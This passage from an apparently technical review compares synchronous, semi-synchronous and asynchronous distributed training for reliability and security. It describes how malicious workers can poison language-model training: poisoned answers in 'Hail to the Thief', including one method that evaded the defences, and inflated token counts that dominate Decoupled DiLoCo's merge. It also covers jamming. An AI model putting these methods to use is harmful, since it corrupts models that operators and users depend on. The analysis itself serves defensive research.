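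The proof alone doesn't show that the model chose the words, because a worker can write any text, run it through the correct version of the model and produce a valid code. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks whether the model would plausibly have chosen the tokens. The scores are less well protected because workers calculate them and the published checks require only that they lie within a permitted range. A worker could apparently mark a wrong answer as right. ECHO-2's workers also calculate their own scores, and its check on incoming samples covers only the data format.

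In *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), malicious workers sent poisoned answers to other workers, which trained on them. On mathematics and coding tasks, some attacks succeeded 100% of the time after as few as 50 training steps. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences: one checks how probable each answer is under the model, and the other uses another language model to judge it. These stopped every attack except one, in which the malicious workers sent correct answers that were much longer than necessary.

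## Synchronous, semi-synchronous and asynchronous training compared

Lidin and colleagues kept fixed rounds in Gauntlet because they could compare workers fairly only if all of them held the same version of the model. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google (2026) instead let groups of machines hold different versions so that training never has to stop. They designed the system for large data centres, where hardware failures are a more common problem than dishonest workers.

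### Training through constant hardware failures

In ordinary synchronous training, one broken chip stops all the others. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. An elastic system recovers faster because it continues with the healthy chips instead of waiting for a repair. But it still has to stop and reorganise, which takes tens of seconds.

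Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into M groups called learners. Each learner acts as one worker, with its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared model on separate processors. Douillard and colleagues split the model into 24 fragments and synchronised one fragment per training step, so each fragment had its turn every 24 steps. A turn works as follows:

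1. The learners train without pausing. After each step, they report how many steps they have taken and how many tokens they have processed since they last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported.
3. It waits slightly longer, for a grace window, so that somewhat slower learners can join.
4. It fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported, averages their changes with weights based on the tokens processed, and takes a momentum step.
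5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own copies of it.

The grace window uses only spare time. Each turn may last as long as two training steps, so

spare time = 2 × time per step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 2 and synchronisation takes 4, there are 4 seconds to spare, and the window can use some of that time. A learner that misses the window keeps training and joins a later merge.

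Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in systems of different sizes. The table shows goodput, the share of the chips' total time spent on useful training steps.

| System | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

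With 16 learners, each has 150,000 of the 2.4 million chips and has a failure about every three and a half minutes. When one learner has a failure, the other 15 continue, so the whole system does about as well as a single elastic system of 150,000 chips.

These percentages come from a simulator that assumes chips fail independently. A power cut that stops several learners at once would do more damage. The real experiments used thousands of chips, not millions, and reproduced the simulated failures by shrinking the batches of training data.

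The failures had little effect on model quality in the largest of these tests. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with failures simulated at the rate for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with eight learners and 69.7% with elastic synchronous training. The effect was larger in the setup that reached 86% goodput, which used 16 learners and failures at the rate for 2.4 million chips. A model with 2 billion parameters averaged 53.4% in that setup, compared with 55.1% for synchronous training without failures. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more training data to reduce this gap.

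In another test, eight learners ran on two types of chip. The slowest was 18% behind the fastest even before Douillard and colleagues added random differences in speed. They in effect compared all three schemes by changing only the quorum and the grace window.

| Setting | Closest scheme | Goodput | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | Synchronous | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
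| Quorum of one, no grace window | Asynchronous | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | Semi-synchronous | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the window, the syncer usually merged one learner at a time, and the model became much worse at tasks with images. A short window restored the quality without leaving any learner idle. The learners' speeds differed only moderately, though, and a window this short would not help a worker that is 100 times slower than the rest.

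### Consistency against availability

Douillard and colleagues compare their design to the CAP theorem, a result about databases spread over several machines. When the network between the machines fails, such a database must either refuse some requests or risk giving outdated answers. For training, they define three similar properties:

- **Consistency:** every chip works with the same synchronised weights.
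- **Availability:** training continues when hardware fails.
- **Partition tolerance:** training continues when the network is slow or broken.

They argue that standard training gives up the second and third properties to keep the first, and that training at very large scale should do the reverse.

This is an analogy, since no theorem shows that training must make the same choice. Training also tolerates inconsistency better than a database does. Two different balances for one bank account are an error, while two slightly different copies of a model can be averaged into a good one. The results above support the argument as long as all learners are honest.

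Consistency matters for security as well as for model quality, which is the argument's main focus. Robust aggregation relies on the forms of consistency that the barrier guarantees, such as a common version and a known set of contributors. Inconsistency also makes a run harder to check. In Decoupled DiLoCo, network timing affects which learners enter each merge, and therefore the final model. The attack on cloud enclaves exploited this kind of freedom.

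Douillard and colleagues partly solve this problem by recording every merge, token count and failure on an "event tape". Replaying the tape reproduces the run bit for bit. They use it for debugging and simulation, but an auditor could also use it to recompute a suspect learner's work. The auditor could not tell from the tape whether somebody had manipulated the timing.

### How much speed the barrier costs

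Waiting for every worker can be extremely slow, but a synchronous server can take the first m gradients and ignore the rest, as Chen and colleagues did with spare workers. Begunov and Tyurin (2026) proved in *Do We Need Asynchronous SGD?* that with the right m, this is nearly as fast as the best possible asynchronous method.

The core of the proof is short. Let tᵢ be the time the i-th fastest worker needs per gradient. A server that waits for the fastest m workers collects m/tₘ gradients per minute. Choose the m that makes this rate as large as possible. Then i/tᵢ ≤ m/tₘ for every i, and dividing by i gives a limit on each worker's own speed, 1/tᵢ. An asynchronous server collects the sum of these speeds, which is at most

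(m/tₘ) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The factor in the second bracket is 1.8 for three workers and only 7.5 for 1,000 workers. This version of the argument applies when gradients are so noisy that the total number collected determines progress. Begunov and Tyurin also cover less noisy gradients and, under further conditions, random computing times.

In a simulation with 1,000 workers, the i-th worker had a computing time of √i seconds. Waiting for all of them took almost 32 seconds per step, but a server that waited for only the first ten converged as fast as the best asynchronous methods. On CIFAR-10, with random computing times that had the same average for every worker, waiting for all workers was at most 1.45 times slower than asynchronous SGD.

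The proof assumes that all workers draw from the same data, so ignoring the slow ones loses nothing. For workers A, B and C, which need two, five and seven minutes, the best choice is m = 1, which means training on A alone. If only C has photographs of dogs, the model never learns about dogs. Huba and colleagues observed this kind of bias in training on phones.

If each worker's data are needed and gradients are noisy, the best possible method takes time proportional to the workers' average computing time instead of the longest. For A, B and C, that is 4.7 minutes instead of seven, so the barrier makes training take at most 1.5 times as long. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) presents Ringleader ASGD, an asynchronous method that reaches this limit without idle workers or discarded gradients. The paper argues that asynchronous methods are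 often faster in practice even where the theory predicts equal speed, because synchronising adds overhead. Begunov and Tyurin disagree. In their test of a small language model on real, identical machines, the two approaches converged at similar rates, and they point out that tools for synchronous communication are highly optimised.

Asynchrony has a clearer advantage when speeds change suddenly. If one worker becomes far faster halfway through training, an asynchronous server can use the extra gradients immediately, while a synchronous server still accepts only one gradient per round from that worker.

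### What a false token count would gain

Decoupled DiLoCo weights each learner's change by

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor rewards the quantity of work. The second is the average batch size, which Douillard and colleagues treat as a measure of quality. The learner reports both counts, and the published algorithm does not check them. Trusting these counts is reasonable when one company runs all the learners, but it would be dangerous in an open training run.

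A similar weakness exists in ordinary federated learning, where servers often weight workers by the size of their datasets. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a "weight attack" in which workers claim to have more data than they do. The server cannot check the claim because the data are private. A false claim raises a worker's weight more under the formula in Decoupled DiLoCo, because the token count enters it twice. If one of eight equal workers doubles its claim, its share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to 22% under the usual rule and to 36% under Decoupled DiLoCo's.

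The share understates the dishonest learner's effect because honest changes reinforce each other very little. Douillard and colleagues found that changes from different learners are almost at right angles to each other. The next table assumes eight learners whose changes have equal length and are exactly at right angles. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the dishonest learner's change and the merged change, where 1 means that the dishonest learner completely determines the merged direction.

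| Report from the dishonest learner | Weight (honest = 1) | Share of total weight | Cosine with merged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counts | 1 | 12.5% | 0.35 |
| 50% more tokens | 2.25 | 24% | 0.65 |
| Twice the tokens | 4 | 36% | 0.83 |
| Ten times the tokens | 100 | 93% | above 0.99 |
| True tokens, but 1 step instead of 24 | 24 | 77% | 0.99 |

A learner that doubles its token count therefore largely determines how the model moves, even though it has little more than a third of the weight. These figures are calculated from the published formula, and the experiments included no dishonest learners.

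The merging rule adds a second weakness. For most of the model, the syncer averages the lengths of the changes separately from their directions, then combines the two. This keeps the merged change from shrinking as the number of learners grows. But if one of eight learners sends a change 1,000 times too long, the average length becomes about 126 times too long, and so does the whole step, even if that learner reports its tokens correctly.

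Recovery after a failure also relies on trust, because a restarted learner copies its weights and optimiser state from another learner. If that learner is malicious, the syncer soon overwrites every fragment of the corrupted weights, but nothing overwrites the optimiser state.

An operator could fix the first two weaknesses fairly easily. If the operator assigns every learner a batch size, the token count can be calculated from the number of steps, and the learner's hardware limits how many steps it can take in a given time. The syncer could also cap the weight and length of each change. These limits would not detect a harmful change of normal size. To guard against that, the syncer would need a robust rule and a quorum large enough to use it.

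### Jamming one worker

An attacker can also harm training by blocking messages. *FLINT* tested this in 2026 with three clients that trained together over a real 5G network. An eavesdropper first used the timing and size of a client's radio transmissions to infer what kind of model the client was training. It then jammed the client's uploads during parts of the training. One set of tests used a convolutional network, a common design for images, and the other used a recurrent network, which processes sequences.

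In synchronous training, the server could not finish a round without the jammed client.

| Synchronous training | Convolutional | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Average round without jamming | 44 s | 26 s |
| Average round with jamming | 243 s | 195 s |
| Increase in total training time | 152% | 157% |
| Final accuracy, no attack | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Final accuracy, attack | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The increases in total time imply that the attacker jammed roughly a third of the rounds in the first case and a quarter in the second. Rounds returned to their normal length as soon as the attack stopped, and the finished models were almost as accurate as models trained without it.

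In asynchronous training, the server kept working but the loss rose. With the convolutional network, jamming only updates 16 to 23 raised the loss to about 4, and the loss recovered within a few updates. Continuous jamming raised it by 6.66 compared with normal training. With the recurrent network, the attacker jammed updates 39 to 45, but the loss kept rising until about update 60. On average, the loss was 1.47 above normal during the jamming and 0.83 above normal for the other updates. The loss then mostly recovered, and final accuracy was 62.6% instead of 62.8%.

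*FLINT* attributes the lasting harm to stale and partial updates that entered the model. Missing data may also have contributed, because jamming one of only three clients removes a third of them. With hundreds of clients, blocking one would probably matter far less to an asynchronous server but could still halt a synchronous one. Even without an attack, the recurrent network was much less accurate in the asynchronous tests than in the synchronous ones, so the two sets of results are not a direct comparison of the schemes.

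If up to f of its n workers may stay silent, a synchronous server can wait for only n − f, as peers do. An attacker that can jam different workers at different times is harder to withstand. If it can jam any 20 of 100 workers at once and change targets at will, it can take away at most 200 minutes of working time in total over ten minutes. Taking half of one worker's time requires five of those minutes, so at most 40 workers can lose that much. At least 60 workers therefore have more than five minutes each to work.

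Begunov and Tyurin proved that waiting for 60 workers is then optimal up to a constant factor. In general, if an attacker can stall a share p of the workers, with p below 40%, the server should wait for a share of 1 − 2p. Their proof assumes that all workers are honest and that a stalled worker later continues where it stopped. Waiting for fewer updates to protect against jamming makes poisoning easier, because fast malicious workers then supply a larger share of the updates.

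### The three schemes side by side

Gao and colleagues distinguish the schemes by whether the server receives updates in batches or one at a time, and with or without delay. The next table adds the other differences that matter for reliability and security. "Measured" means an experiment showed the effect. "Proved" covers theorems and direct consequences of the rule for accepting updates. "Argued" means the claim rests on reasoning or on a calculation for one set-up.

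| Scheme | Effect of a slow worker | Staleness | Room for duplicates | Influence of fast attackers | Comparison group for a defence | Exposure to denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Delays every round, unless the server has spare workers (measured) | None for honest updates (proved) | One place per identity, so copies need colluding workers or Sybil identities (proved) | None if the server waits for everyone; with spare workers, attackers can take the first places (proved) | All collected updates, from one version (proved) | High: one blocked worker stalls the round if there is no deadline (measured) |
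| Semi-synchronous | Misses some merges while others continue (measured) | With a buffer of K, about 1/K of the asynchronous maximum (proved) | One worker can fill several places unless the server prevents it (proved) | Can be large: 20% of workers could fill almost 40% of a buffer in PoiSAFL's tests (argued) | A batch from mixed versions, in which honest updates differ more (measured) | Low if the honest workers can form a quorum alone (proved) |
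| Asynchronous | Delays nobody but contributes fewer updates (measured) | n − 1 on average with n busy workers (proved) | Every copy can change the model unless the server checks for it (proved) | No limit without a cap per worker (proved) | No batch, only past updates, estimates or trusted data (proved) | Training continues, but the loss can rise and stay high after jamming (measured) |

The table describes the plain version of each scheme, but many defences make a system more like one in another row. BASGD lets an asynchronous server compare a batch of updates, and Kardam's frequency filter reintroduces some of the waiting of synchronous training. A deadline, as in Gauntlet, protects a synchronous system from silent workers but also excludes slow ones.

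### Is synchronous training safer?

Synchronous training makes it harder to hide a harmful update or to gain influence by sending more updates, but it doesn't prevent poisoning. Researchers have shown that attackers in synchronous training can stay within the normal spread of honest updates, copy an unusual honest worker or block the updates that teach a particular class.

Dahan and Levy point out that earlier work on synchronous training found it essential to combine a good robust rule with the use of each worker's past updates, not just its latest one. Suppose honest gradients vary randomly by about 1, and an attacker adds 0.5 to each of its updates. No single update looks suspicious, but averaging over 100 rounds shrinks the honest variation to about 0.1, so the added 0.5 stands out. Momentum has this effect, which is one reason MoNNA and BASGDm use it.

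Delay alone may not make training less secure. Dahan and Levy compared their error bound for asynchronous training with the best known bound for synchronous training. When workers take turns, so that all delays are equal, the two bounds differ by at most a constant factor for the same number of gradients and the same malicious share. This result depends on the strict conditions of their proof, including its limit on malicious updates. It suggests that asynchronous training is more exposed mainly because real attackers can choose when and how often they send updates.

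Experiments have not established how large the difference is in practice, because Pang and colleagues' comparison did not expose the schemes to equal numbers of malicious updates. A fairer test would use the same workers and running time for every scheme, with an attacker that adapts to each one.

The barrier is a weakness if the attacker wants to stop training rather than corrupt the model. The attacker needs no access to the data or the defence, only a way to keep one required worker from responding. Stalling is at least easy to notice, and it did almost no harm to *FLINT*'s synchronous models. But a company that must deliver a model by a deadline may prefer a slightly worse model to none.

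### When each scheme is the better choice

For training among strangers, synchronous rounds with a deadline are usually the best choice if any worker can do any of the work. This is often the case when training language models, because the operator can give public text to anyone. Ignoring slow workers then wastes their computing power but loses no irreplaceable data, and Begunov and Tyurin's result suggests that the loss of speed is moderate. The operator still needs to use a robust aggregation rule, draw on past updates and limit Sybil identities. It should wait for as many workers as it can without letting malicious ones halt the round.

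A semi-synchronous scheme is better when failures are frequent and workers' speeds differ moderately. In a single company's data centres, a quorum of one with a grace window can be enough, as in Decoupled DiLoCo. Among hospitals that know each other but do not fully trust each other's computers, the quorum has to be much larger. Each hospital should contribute only one update per merge, and the server should compare each update with others of similar staleness. Another reason to choose this scheme is the need for secure aggregation, which requires several updates at a time.

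The case for asynchronous training is strongest when workers' speeds differ greatly or change without warning, and the slow workers hold data that no others have, as with the phones in Meta's system. Asynchronous training is safest when the operator can trust the software on the workers. Otherwise, the server should record model versions itself, limit each worker's contribution, and test updates on trusted data if it has any.

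The hardest case is a group of strangers whose speeds and data differ widely. Leaving out slow workers biases the model, waiting for them lets any one of them stall training, and accepting their late updates makes malicious updates harder to detect. An operator may do better to reduce the work given to slow workers, for instance by using smaller models or fewer local steps, so that they can report on time.
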